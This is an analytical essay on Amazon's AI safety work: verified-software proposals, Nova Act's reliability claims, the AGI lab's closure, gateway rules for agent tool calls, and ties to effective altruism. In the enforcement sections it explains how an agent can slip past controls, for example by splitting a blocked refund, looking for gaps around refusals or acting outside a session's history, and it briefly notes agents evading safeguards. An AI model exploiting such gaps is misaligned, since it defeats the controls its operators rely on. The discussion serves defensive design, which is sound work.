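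Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that a world model can leave out irrelevant detail and use cautious assumptions where the facts are uncertain. For example, it could allow for every way a person might plausibly behave instead of predicting what they will do. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. These are good reasons to build such models, but the more cautious the assumptions, the harder it is to prove that anything useful is safe.

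They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans to harm people, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan in advance.

The strongest case for optimism is probably that AI is making proofs easier to find. Dickson doubts that this will help in time. Even if it does, easier proofs won't provide the missing biological data or a definition of harm. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He also argues that developers who gave up on generally capable AI to build only such software couldn't compete with those who didn't.

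### How far ARc is from a guarantee of this kind

ARc has a specification and a verifier but no world model. It can prove that a statement about refunds follows from a set of rules, but it can't predict what someone will do after reading it. It also proves nothing about the language model that wrote the statement. The finding would be the same even if that model could explain how to make a nerve agent or gave dangerous advice in its next reply.

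AWS's older work on infrastructure is closer to the proposal. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a data centre that provably keeps customers' work separate and prevents unauthorised programs from using its computers. The specification could include legal limits on how much computing power anyone may use. AWS already proves parts of its authorisation software correct, and the world model would be manageable because AWS designed most of the system the model would describe. Such a data centre could make it harder to train a dangerous model in secret.

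## Reliability and the AGI lab

An AI agent that fills in forms on other companies' websites is much harder to prove correct than AWS's own software, because the sites change without notice and nobody has a formal definition of a properly filled-in form. Developers instead run such agents many times and count how often they succeed. *Amazon Nova Act* (2025), AWS's service card for Amazon's browser agent, defines reliability as a "high success rate for a supported workflow".

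Amazon opened a lab in San Francisco in 2024 to build dependable agents, and its safety framework lists the lab as an investment in safety research. Whether the lab's work counts as safety research depends partly on how reliability differs from safety.

### What 90 per cent means

Amazon claims 90 per cent reliability for Nova Act. If an agent books ten business trips, and each booking independently has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance that all ten succeed, each booking would need about a 99 per cent chance of success.

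Errors also compound across the steps within a task. Amazon's *Useful, reliable agents from prototype to production* describes a customer that registers people for public benefits and gave Nova Act a single instruction that led to 93 steps. An agent that got each step right 99 per cent of the time, and couldn't recover from mistakes, would complete all 93 steps in 39 per cent of attempts. It would need to get about 99.9 per cent of steps right to finish 90 per cent of the time.

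Real failures often aren't independent. If a travel site changes its booking page, all ten bookings may fail together. An average of 90 per cent could also come from nine workflows that always work and a tenth that never does. That would be easier to manage than ten workflows that each fail at random one time in ten, because the company could stop using the agent for the one that fails.

The number of attempts also affects how precise a measured success rate is. An agent that succeeds 9 times out of 10 could have a true success rate between about 56 per cent and nearly 100 per cent. With 900 successes out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 88 to 92 per cent.

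Unlike a proof, a success rate is only an estimate for tasks like those tested, and it doesn't identify which attempts will fail.

A reliability rate also counts all failures equally. VentureBeat's coverage of Nova Act quotes an example of an agent that should update a customer record but deletes the whole database one time in ten. An agent that timed out one time in ten and left the data unchanged would also be 90 per cent reliable, but far less dangerous. An agent can also be reliable at something harmful, such as fraud.

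AWS reports safety separately from reliability. On one private set of prompts asking for help with harms such as fraud or weapons, AWS found that Nova Act blocked 96.4 per cent. An average is less useful for judging safety than reliability, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version gets through, whereas an ordinary customer has no reason to seek out the tasks that the agent gets wrong. AWS also warns that it can't guarantee Nova Act will resist every prompt injection, and it recommends limiting which websites the agent may visit.

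### Adept, Luan and Abbeel

The lab's full name was the Amazon AGI SF Lab. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that would match or exceed human mental abilities. Amazon started the lab with several dozen people from Adept, a start-up that built agents that use computers and web browsers as people do. Amazon had hired most of Adept's founding team and licensed its technology. David Luan, Adept's co-founder and chief executive, became head of the lab.

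Luan announced the lab in December 2024 with Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher and professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Abbeel had come to Amazon that August from Covariant, a robotics company he co-founded. Amazon described the deal as hiring about a quarter of Covariant's staff and taking a non-exclusive licence to its models, though several news reports call it an acquisition.

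Amazon wrote that the lab's first aim was to build "useful AI agents that can take actions in the digital and physical worlds". Luan and Abbeel wanted agents that could learn from human feedback, correct themselves and infer what people want. They planned to keep the team small so that each researcher would have more computing power.

### How Nova Act works and how the lab trained it

Nova Act, the lab's main product, came out as a research preview in March 2025 and as a full AWS service that December. A developer describes a task in English, and the software sends the description to the model with a screenshot of the web page. The model reasons about what to do next and proposes an action, such as clicking a button. After a guardrail checks the action, ordinary browser-automation software carries it out and takes a new screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished,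 up to a limit of 100 steps.

The lab trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. The model practised in "gyms", simulated copies of travel sites, customer databases and other business software, where an agent can make mistakes such as booking the wrong flight without costing anyone money. Amazon reported running thousands of tasks in hundreds of these environments.

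Much of the practice was deliberately dull. Amazon's *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents* explains that the lab talked about building "normcore agents", which are exceptionally good at simple, boring interactions. A gym might isolate one such skill and vary the conditions. This was sensible because small error rates add up over long tasks. An agent that mishandles 1 drop-down menu in 100 will often fail on a form that has dozens of them.

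Training in simulation has two weaknesses. The simulated website may differ from the real one, and the agent learns only what the gym's test of success rewards. For example, a test that checks the date of a flight booking but not the rest of the basket gives full reward to an agent that also buys unrequested travel insurance. Amazon's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* lists verifying success at scale among the problems the lab had to solve.

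### Where the 90 per cent comes from

Amazon has attached similar figures to quite different things:

- In March 2025, Amazon said it had focused on scoring above 90 per cent in internal tests of awkward page elements, such as date pickers and pop-ups. It put the best models' success on whole browser tasks at 30 to 60 per cent.
- A few months later, Amazon claimed "90%+ end-to-end reliability" on early business customers' use cases.
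- In December 2025, Amazon claimed 90 per cent for browser workflows that early customers had built.
- AWS also advertised "over 90% task reliability at scale", without limiting the claim to early customers.

The December figure is Amazon's own claim about its customers' workflows. Amazon's announcements don't specify how many customers or attempts it covers, whether Amazon or the customers did the counting, or whether a task counts as a success if the agent asks a person for help, which Nova Act can do. The service card calls a workflow successful only if it has no errors that need manual intervention, but doesn't mention the 90 per cent figure. No outside measurement of the success rate has been found.

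Early customers probably also chose tasks that suited the agent and adjusted their instructions until it worked. This approach is reasonable, and AWS recommends it, but a new customer with a messier website shouldn't expect 90 per cent reliability at first. AWS tells customers to measure reliability on their own workflows.

Amazon's benchmark claims also call for some caution. In March 2025 it claimed "best-in-class performance" for Nova Act on tests including GroundUI Web, which measures how well a model can find and use parts of a web page. In Amazon's own results, Nova Act scored 80.5 per cent on that test, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 82.5 and OpenAI's agent at 82.3. Nova Act beat both on two other tests.

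A figure near 90 per cent was not unusual for browser agents by then. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) notes that Browser Use, a rival framework, had a reported score of 89.1 per cent on 586 benchmark tasks, and warns that such scores are a poor guide to performance on long workflows or safety in everyday use. The two figures come from different tasks, so they don't show which agent is better.

Some customers need much more than 90 per cent reliability. Amazon's *Building AI agents that actually work* quotes the head of Sola Systems, an automation company, on using Nova Act for processes that run "hundreds of thousands of times per month where errors aren't acceptable". At 90 per cent, 100,000 attempts would produce 10,000 failures, so Sola must either achieve a far higher rate or catch the failures.

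Using the model less can improve reliability. Amazon's satellite internet business, Leo, has Nova Act work through each test of its website once and record its actions. Later runs replay the recording, which is three times faster and prevents the model from taking a different action. Leo uses the model again when the website changes.

### Was it safety research?

In the framework, Amazon lists the lab under "Investments in advanced AI safety R&D", along with a competition called the Trusted AI Challenge. Amazon says such initiatives help it find "promising approaches towards aligning our frontier models".

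There is little published work to support this. Luan and Abbeel don't mention safety in their announcement. The last ten posts that Amazon lists for the lab, from December 2025 to May 2026, cover subjects such as agent training, tools and interfaces, and include a podcast about the science of intelligence. None has a title or summary about alignment or dangerous capabilities, and no safety paper by the lab was found. The lab may have published safety work earlier or kept it internal.

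The best argument for Amazon's description is that an agent is better aligned, in an ordinary sense, when it understands what its user wants and notices its own mistakes. An agent that books a flight without insurance when told to has followed its user's intentions. Nova Act's developers also trained it to resist prompt injection, which is clearly security work.

But more reliable agents could worsen the dangers the framework covers. The lab was trying to help agents complete long chains of steps, and difficulty doing this had limited Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite in the hacking and research tests. The lab's research may have been worth doing, but I think "agent research with some safety benefits" would have been a more accurate label.

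### The lab closes

Amazon's AI leadership changed well before the lab closed. In a memo of 17 December 2025, *Andy Jassy makes Amazon leadership announcement*, Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, put Peter DeSantis in charge of chips, quantum computing and the AGI organisation, which built Nova. Rohit Prasad, who had run the AGI organisation, was leaving at the end of the year. Jassy chose Abbeel to lead the frontier model research team, which builds the base model.

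Luan announced his own departure in February 2026, writing that "with AGI so close" he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new capabilities (Bonifield, 2026, *Amazon's AGI lab leader is leaving*).

On 22 July 2026 Amazon cut an undisclosed number of jobs in its AGI organisation. The Information then reported that the San Francisco lab was closing, and an Amazon spokesperson confirmed the site's closure to GeekWire. The spokesperson said frontier model research would continue under Abbeel. Nova Act stayed on sale.

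### What Amazon confirmed about Nova

Unnamed insiders told Business Insider that Amazon was winding down most of the Nova family. *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul*, a Reuters story of 28 July in Asharq Al-Awsat, lists the products they named: Nova Premier, Nova Omni, the video generator Reel and the image generator Canvas. According to Mint, engineers called the new status "KTLO", for "keep the lights on". Existing customers could still use the models, but nobody was developing them.

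The insiders also described DeSantis moving engineers and computing power from many projects to a few. Abbeel's group, Frontier Model Research, gained the most; it was working on a new flagship model for AWS's annual conference. Many employees had not expected the layoffs or the lab's closure, because the company had treated frontier research as some of its most prized work.

Amazon didn't confirm the list of models. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the company continually changes its range, would keep supporting the Nova models customers rely on, and was investing in the next generation of frontier research. 李 reports in *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型”* that Amazon also promised customers clear migration paths, which suggests that it plans to retire at least one model.

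Later events support the insiders' account. Amazon released Ergo at the conference in December. PCQuest's *AWS re:Invent 2026* credits a chart of Ergo's test results to "Amazon Frontier Model Research", which suggests that Abbeel's group built it. DeSantis said at the conference that Amazon had gone quiet because it "needed some time to retool", according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026).

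Given Ergo, it now looks more as though Amazon made the July cuts to concentrate on one model instead of many. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* gave a popular interpretation of the cuts, that Amazon had stopped trying to build the most intelligent model itself.

### Where the staff went

Little public information is available about the lab's staff. GeekWire, citing The Information, reports that the team had about 80 people at its peak and that more than a dozen of the Adept hires, including Luan, had left. Amazon said affected employees could look for other jobs in the company. Those in the United States would receive 90 days of pay and benefits and remain eligible for severance, according to Quartz (2026). None of these reports gives the number who joined Abbeel's group.

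The same coverage doesn't mention what happened to the people who worked on responsible AI for Nova. Artvoice's *Amazon Cut Jobs In Its AGI Unit* (2026) reports that employees in post-training and model customisation wrote on LinkedIn that they had lost their jobs. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests during post-training, along with many other skills. The cuts could therefore have affected safety work, but the article doesn't establish that they did.

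The reorganisation probably also changed who is told about a dangerous result. Under the framework, a senior vice president receives threshold reports, and for Ergo that is presumably DeSantis. He also runs the business that makes the chips on which AWS offers Ergo, which gives him another reason to want a launch.

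## Enforcing rules on agents from outside the model

Practice can raise the share of tasks that an agent gets right, as Amazon's lab tried to do with Nova Act. But a company that lets an agent pay refunds also wants to be sure that the agent never makes certain payments. One way to get this assurance is external enforcement, in which a separate program checks each action the agent proposes against a set of rules, then permits or refuses it. The check doesn't depend on the agent's reasons, so it applies equally whether the agent misread the policy, was tricked by a customer or was pursuing its own aim.

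This works because a language model can't pay anyone by itself. It writes a request that names a tool, such as an airline's payment system, and gives details such as the amount. Other software then calls the tool, so a company can add a check between the request and the call. *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) describes this check as a box around the agent. Brooker, who works on agent safety at AWS, argues that the box has to be outside the agent because companies use agents for their ability to find unexpected ways of doing things.

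### How it differs from other safeguards

Alignment training makes a model less likely to propose a bad refund. External enforcement blocks the refund if the model proposes it anyway, without changing the model. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor, because prompt injection or hallucination can defeat both its training and its written instructions.

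A content filter usually has to judge what a text means, for example whether a message is a threat, and it will sometimes be wrong. An enforcement rule can use the separate fields of a tool request, such as the user's name and the amount, and comparing two amounts requires no judgement.

ARc, a Bedrock feature, checks a chatbot's answers against a policy but doesn't check its actions. If an airline's chatbot promises a customer $350 when the limit is $200, external enforcement will stop the payment, but the customer will still have the promise in writing. ARc could flag the promise, but it wouldn't stop an agent from paying the money without mentioning it, so the airline needs both checks.

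AWS also considers two older ways of controlling software. A fixed sequence of steps is predictable but removes the flexibility that makes an agent useful. Human approval of each action works for critical operations, but people who must approve hundreds of requests may stop reading them.

### Policy controls in AgentCore

AgentCore is AWS's platform for building and running agents. AWS previewed the platform's policy controls in December 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*) and made them generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). The agent runs in an isolated environment, and network controls let it send data only through a gateway. The gateway refuses every tool call unless a rule permits it. If the rules would never permit a tool, the gateway leaves it off the agent's list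 of tools.

The rules are in Cedar, the policy language whose engine AWS partly verified. This one permits refunds up to $200:

```
permit(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount <= 200 };
```

Companies can also write the rule in English and have a language model translate it. Ordinary software then checks that the translation refers to real tools and fields, and a solver looks for logical mistakes. In one of AWS's examples, a rule meant to permit refunds only for customers in the "Gold" or "Platinum" tier instead requires them to be in both. Nobody can be in both tiers, so the rule never permits anything, and the solver reports this.

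The solver would not catch the error if the language model wrote a limit of $2,000 instead of $200, because both limits make logical sense. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* therefore tells customers to check that the generated rule matches what they wanted. It also warns against vague rules, such as allowing transfers "when the amount is reasonable".

Comparing two versions of a policy can reveal mistakes that are easy to miss. AWS describes a shop that excludes limited-edition products from bulk discounts, then changes the exclusion to apply only to orders of more than 200 items. The new version allows a discount on an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old version refused, even though the extra condition looks stricter. The analysis shows that the new version is more permissive.

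### Proofs about rules and checks on actions

AWS uses a solver to prove properties of the rules before the agent acts. The proofs cover all possible requests, so they can show that a rule never permits anything or that one rule cancels out another. Once the agent is running, the gateway applies the rules to one request at a time. Refusing a $350 refund only requires comparing two numbers, which a line of code in the refund tool could do just as reliably. But with the gateway, a security team can read, analyse and change the rules in one place instead of searching the code of dozens of tools.

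These proofs don't cover the model or show that each tool does only what its name suggests. Brooker mentions in a footnote that tools must not have unexpected side effects. For example, if cancelling a booking automatically triggers a full refund, an agent with permission to cancel can pay out $350 without using the refund tool.

The gateway also has to rely on information it can't check. AWS points out that a customer's tier can come from a signed identity token, which the model can't alter, but the model fills in fields such as the quantity ordered. One of AWS's sample rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after an order, but it takes the order date from the tool request. If the model gets the date wrong, the rule could allow a refund on an older order, unless the refund tool looks up the date itself.

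### Two refunds of $175

A customer asks an airline's agent for a $350 refund on a booking. The agent proposes the refund, and the gateway blocks it because the limit is $200. The agent then proposes two refunds of $175. Cedar evaluates each request separately, so both pass, and the customer receives $350. The gateway enforced the rule correctly, but the airline had written a limit on each payment when it wanted a limit on the total.

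Brooker's example of a better rule allows only one refund per order. But Cedar can't check for earlier refunds unless other software supplies that information, and the rule he prints limits only the amount.

AWS addressed this gap in August 2026 with Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with rules about what an agent has already done. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), these rules can require approval before an action, count how often something has happened or keep a running total. The airline could use a running total to limit refunds on a booking to $200, but the result depends on which amounts the total includes.

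| Agent's request | Limit on each refund | Limit on completed refunds plus the new one | Limit on all requested refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refund of $350 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| $175, then $175 after the first is complete | Both pass | Second refused | Second refused |
| Two refunds of $175 at the same moment | Both pass | Both pass | Second refused |
| $175 in one session and $175 in the next | Both pass | Both pass | Both pass |

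A limit on completed refunds fails when requests arrive together, because the gateway checks each one before the others are complete. InfoQ describes an AWS example in which three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 get past a $5,000 limit. Counting requests instead solves this problem, but failed refunds may then count toward the limit and block a legitimate one later.

None of these rules catches a customer who comes back in a new session. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the history covers only one session, so each new session starts a new count, and that the software calling the gateway supplies the session's ID. A rule also can't look back more than 24 hours. To limit the total over the life of a booking, the airline would do better to have the refund tool check its own payment records.

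Another drawback of Dogwood's rules about history is that Cedar's analysis tools can't handle them. An airline that adds a running total gets a more complete set of rules but can prove less about those rules. InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason.

### Greenlight

AWS Greenlight, in preview since December 2026, helps companies write and enforce rules for agents. A language model drafts the rules from material such as business procedures, security standards and records of the agent's past tool calls. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), automated reasoning then checks for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could exceed its approved access. Before accepting a change, staff can see which past calls it would have blocked. Greenlight installs the approved rules in AgentCore's gateway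 or in Strands Box, an open-source isolated environment for agents.

In Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, AWS vice president Shawn Bice explains that Greenlight searches the possible combinations of tool calls for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it shows the customer a counterexample, and if none exists, it has proved that the agent stays within its limits. Bice added that the proof holds only for the rules and the system that the customer has specified and modelled. Such a search could find that two $175 refunds together exceed $200, but only if someone had written a $200 limit on the total.

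When he launched Greenlight, AWS chief executive Garman made the stronger claim that mathematical logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" (quoted in ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). This can't be right as long as a language model drafts the rules, because no one has found a way to guarantee that the model's translations are faithful. His related claim that an agent can't break a specified rule is easier to defend.

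Garman also said that an agent with a 0.1 per cent error rate would succeed only about 35 per cent of the time over 1,000 loops. The figure is closer to 37 per cent if the errors are independent. Blocking the wrong steps would prevent damage, but would raise the success rate only if the agent then found the right ones.

Bice's example of a rule, never leave a passenger stranded, has the same difficulty. A gateway could block the agent from canceling a passenger's seat until the agent has booked another, but the gateway can't find a free seat after a storm. Dogwood's developers plan for the language to support rules about what must eventually happen.

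Coverage of the launch doesn't explain how Greenlight models a company's tools, how often its draft rules are wrong or what it does if the solver runs out of time. It is also unclear whether the proofs cover rules about an agent's history. AWS describes Strands Box as "powered by Dogwood", and Cedar's tools can't analyse Dogwood's history rules, though Greenlight may use another method.

Delta Air Lines, which helped AWS develop Greenlight, still has people supervise its agents. It also built its own switch that can cut off an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*.

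AWS announced two related services alongside Greenlight. IAM for Agents gives each agent its own verifiable identity, so a company can grant it narrower access than the employee it works for has. AWS Assurance collects evidence for compliance reviews.

### Garman's case for engineering over intentions

On 23 November 2026, about a week before the launch, Garman published an essay making the general case for this approach. As quoted by Hindustan Times, he wrote that companies earn trust "by engineering systems so that outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them", rather than by making promises about their intentions. He compared a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, which is a last resort and not the main protection. He also wrote that agents should have no more permissions than the person using them, and that developers should stress-test their controls and monitor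 their models.

The essay rightly points out that an airline can read and test its refund rules but has no comparably reliable way to find out what a model intends. Companies already treat their staff similarly, for example by limiting how much an employee can pay out without a second signature, however honest that employee seems.

For outcomes to be under control regardless of the model, though, at least three things must be true:

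- The company can specify which actions are harmful.
- Every action passes through the gate.
- The actions that the gate permits are harmless in combination.

Many harms are harder to specify than a refund limit. A rule can list the people an agent may email, but it can't easily detect a trade secret that has been reworded. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a Dogwood rule can use a score from a content filter, such as an estimate of how likely a request is to be an attack. The gateway will apply the cut-off exactly, but it can still allow an attack or block a harmless request if the score is wrong.

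AWS's gateway controls only the tool calls that go through it. An agent on an employee's laptop or inside another company's software may never use it. Even within AWS, rules about history don't control requests from a gateway to an agent in a different account or region. Van der Hout, the Forrester analyst, told Observer that large companies will have agents on several clouds and need to govern them together, a problem she doesn't think the industry has fully solved. AWS's security service Continuum will be able to find agents in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, according to Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*, but that alone would not let AWS control them.

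The gate also has to withstand an agent that tries to get past it. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents breached computer systems and evaded safeguards.

The two $175 refunds show that permitted actions can be harmful in combination. A more serious example is an agent that is allowed both to read salary records and to email suppliers. Dogwood can forbid outside contact after an agent has read confidential data, but the rule covers only one session. If one agent reads the records and passes them to another, the second agent's session may not show where they came from. AWS plans to add support for multi-agent systems to Greenlight.

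Garman's argument also assumes that whoever runs the agent wants to control it. AWS's customers write their own rules, so the gate that protects an airline from its agent doesn't protect the public from a customer with bad intentions. Someone who downloads Ergo to plan an attack can run it without a gate. The model inside the agent therefore matters a great deal for preventing the misuse that Amazon's safety framework targets.

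### Do the controls need to be complete?

Garman could reply that no safeguard is complete and that several incomplete ones can still be very useful. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 wrong refunds a year. If the gateway stops 900 and staff catch half of the rest, 50 get through. With a limit of $200 each, they cost the airline at most $10,000 a year. AWS presents its controls as layers. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* describes a strategy called "Trust in Depth", whose four parts are Scope, Know, Bound and Observe, and Computertrends quotes Bice as calling Greenlight just one tool in a set.

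This is a good defence of external enforcement, but it weakens the claim that control doesn't depend on the model. If the rules have gaps, the model's behaviour determines how often those gaps cause harm. One agent might split a refund by accident once in 10,000 conversations, while another that looks for ways around every refusal might do it on its first day. Brooker is right that alignment isn't sufficient for safety, but he credits it mainly with improving things like success rates and costs. It also makes an agent less likely to exploit gaps in the rules.

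Layers also help less when they share a weakness. If the staff who review refunds use the same $200 limit, they will probably approve both payments of $175. An outside tester who doesn't start from the airline's rules is more likely to notice the problem, which is one reason to follow van der Hout's advice about independent assurance.

An auditor can already examine an airline's Cedar rules without relying on AWS, because Cedar and its analysis tool are open source. The auditor can also send split, simultaneous and repeated refund requests through the gateway to see which ones pass. It is harder for an outsider to confirm that nothing can bypass AWS's gateway or isolated environment, because AWS runs both.

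## Whether this is a safety tradition separate from effective altruism

Different teams at Amazon developed its proofs about software, its rules for agents and its thresholds for dangerous models. Most of this work did not obviously depend on effective altruism (EA), the movement that provided early funding and staff for work on catastrophic AI risk, so Amazon might have a safety tradition of its own. There appears to be no published argument that it does, so the evidence has to come from what the people involved have built, written and paid for.

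### What would make a tradition separate

A safety tradition is more than a set of products. It should have at least:

- an account of the danger, meaning what could go wrong and for whom;
- methods for preventing it;
- a standard of evidence, meaning what it takes to convince its members that something is safe;
- a way of training people;
- institutions, such as conferences, research teams and standards bodies;
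- funding that doesn't depend on another tradition's supporters.

Aviation safety has all of these. Engineers and investigators study crashes and near misses, manufacturers test aircraft against agreed standards, universities and airlines train the staff, and passengers and taxpayers pay for the work.

Traditions borrow from each other, so separateness is a matter of degree. The inventor of TLA+ worked at Microsoft for many years, but AWS's use of the language does not make its safety work part of Microsoft's. A more useful test is how much of Amazon's work would be missing if EA had never existed.

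### What counts as a tie to EA

An organisation can be tied to EA by taking money from an EA donor, hiring people who came through EA programmes, adopting an idea that EA-funded researchers developed, or running a test that they wrote. Some of these ties matter more than others. A research group could close if it lost its main funder, but it might need only a few months' work to replace a benchmark.

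The most important funder in this case is Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, a couple VentureBeat describes as prominent in effective altruism.

None of these ties shows what a particular person believes. A virologist who writes test questions for a project funded by Open Philanthropy may share the funder's views, disagree with them or never have thought about them. Worrying about a catastrophe doesn't make someone an effective altruist either. Governments agreed on a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, about four decades before effective altruism got its name.

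### Formal methods and cloud security

Computer scientists were already working out how to prove programs correct in the 1960s. AWS began using formal methods in 2011 to find design errors in its services. Byron Cook, who started its automated reasoning group, had worked on software verification in academia and industry. These engineers worried about bugs and badly worded policies that could lose a customer's data or expose it to strangers, and they valued proofs that a computer could check above other evidence.

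This work also has its own training and publication routes. Researchers usually learn formal methods during a doctorate, and some then do internships at AWS. *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, for example, has lead authors who did such internships. Researchers publish at academic conferences such as Computer Aided Verification. Amazon pays for the work because it protects the cloud business and sometimes makes cloud services faster.

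The proofs are part of a broader security culture, nearly all of which would make sense at a company that didn't train AI models. Amazon calls security "job zero" for every employee and lists "when in doubt, escalate" and "no blame" among its principles. A no-blame rule encourages people to report their own mistakes, and airlines have similar rules for pilots. Amazon also requires two people for its more sensitive operations and keeps records of physical access to its data centres for at least ten years.

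No EA funding for Amazon's formal-methods work has turned up, but researchers who use proofs can still be influenced by EA. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, founded a research centre at Berkeley with support from Open Philanthropy. The grant supported the centre rather than that paper, but EA-linked money has still reached people who want proofs about advanced AI.

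### Responsible AI

Amazon uses "responsible AI" for a much wider set of concerns. In advice to public-sector customers, AWS divides it into eight dimensions: fairness, explainability, privacy and security, safety, controllability, veracity and robustness, governance, and transparency. AWS also says there that responsible AI is fundamentally about respecting the law, human rights and values such as equity and privacy.

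This research community often studies harms that have already happened. *Responsible AI in Industry* (Kenthapadi, Packer and colleagues, 2021), a conference tutorial by staff of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, used an example from 1997. A Massachusetts agency had released the medical histories of state employees without their names. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter roll for the city of Cambridge for $20 and used it to identify the record of the state's governor, William Weld. According to the tutorial's slides, a postcode, birth date and gender uniquely identify 64 per cent of Americans.

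Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, two of the best-known researchers in Amazon's programme, are computer science professors at the University of Pennsylvania. They published a book, *The Ethical Algorithm*, in November 2019 (Amazon Science, *Amazon Scholars Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth discuss the ethics*). Kearns became an Amazon Scholar in June 2020, which lets him work for both the company and the university (Amazon Science, *Michael Kearns*). Both recall that before joining Amazon they had written papers proposing mathematical definitions of fairness and algorithms that enforce them (Amazon Science, *Responsible AI in the wild*).

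A definition of fairness might require a model to have equal error rates for men and women. A bank's model that rejects 10 per cent of the men who would have repaid a loan and 20 per cent of the women who would have would fail this definition, even if it is right about most applicants of both sexes. The bank can measure the gap, but it can't determine mathematically which definition of fairness to adopt.

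Privacy research can provide stronger evidence. Amazon Science's *Aaron Roth* lists a book he wrote with Cynthia Dwork on differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if the following holds for every set of results *S* and every two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record:

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ exp(ε) × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*)

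exp(ε) is the number *e* raised to the power ε. If ε is 0.1, including a patient's record can raise the probability of any published result by at most about 11 per cent, so someone who sees the result learns very little about whether the patient was in the database. Researchers prove this about the procedure in advance, so they don't have to test it against every possible attacker. Even within Amazon, then, Cook's group is not the only one that uses proof.

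Amazon can also apply the label "responsible AI" to nearly everything else it does. AWS's *Responsible AI* defines veracity and robustness as getting correct outputs even from unexpected or hostile inputs, which would cover ARc. It defines controllability as having ways to monitor and steer an AI system, which would cover the gateway that blocks an agent's refunds. It defines safety as preventing harmful output and misuse, which would cover both profanity and instructions for making a nerve agent. These definitions give customers a useful checklist, but they are too broad to show how dangerous each harm is or which harms a company should address first.

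This strand also has no known tie to effective altruism. Its researchers came from university work on bias and privacy, present their results at machine-learning conferences, and work for Amazon and the universities.

### METR and the origins of the framework

The Frontier Model Safety Framework has much closer ties to EA, mostly through METR, the nonprofit that gave Amazon feedback on the draft. METR says it introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023 and that the first company tried one that September. Under such a policy, developers should measure what their models can do and scale up their safeguards to match.

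Amazon's choice of dangers is also typical. METR found that these policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and Amazon has one threshold for each. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered the same three domains. A company that started from its own experience of running a cloud would probably not have put biological weapons near the top, though the list is sensible enough that Amazon could have reached it independently.

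METR has clear funding ties to effective altruism. It lists money from several sources, including pooled funds from Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which both direct donations to causes that many effective altruists favour, and grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has also appealed for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum.

It would be misleading to call METR simply an EA group. Its first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative's funders include the Gates Foundation, which isn't an EA organisation. METR also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and it doesn't mention EA in its description of itself.

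METR accepts no funding from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to gifts from employees of AI labs, within limits, but METR's *Why donate?* now rules out gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. METR's donors, some of whom have EA ties, therefore presumably helped pay for the outside review of Amazon's models.

### Who made the tests

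Amazon also took most of its public tests from outside the company. METR made RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning tasks that Amazon used to test automated AI research. Several others have ties to Open Philanthropy or to people who work on catastrophic risk.

- WMDP, the set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, came from a large consortium that the Center for AI Safety led. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a grant of $5.16 million to the center. Open Philanthropy recommended another $4.03 million in April 2023, and Open Philanthropy (2023) added a final $1.87 million that October, meant to last about a year. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that the center got more than 90 per cent of its funding this way.
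- ProtocolQA, the questions about faulty laboratory procedures, is part of a benchmark from the nonprofit FutureHouse. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.95 million over two years for FutureHouse to create biology benchmarks. It doesn't name ProtocolQA, so the money may have gone to other tests.
- Cybench provided hacking challenges for Nova Premier. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, thank Open Philanthropy for funding their work.
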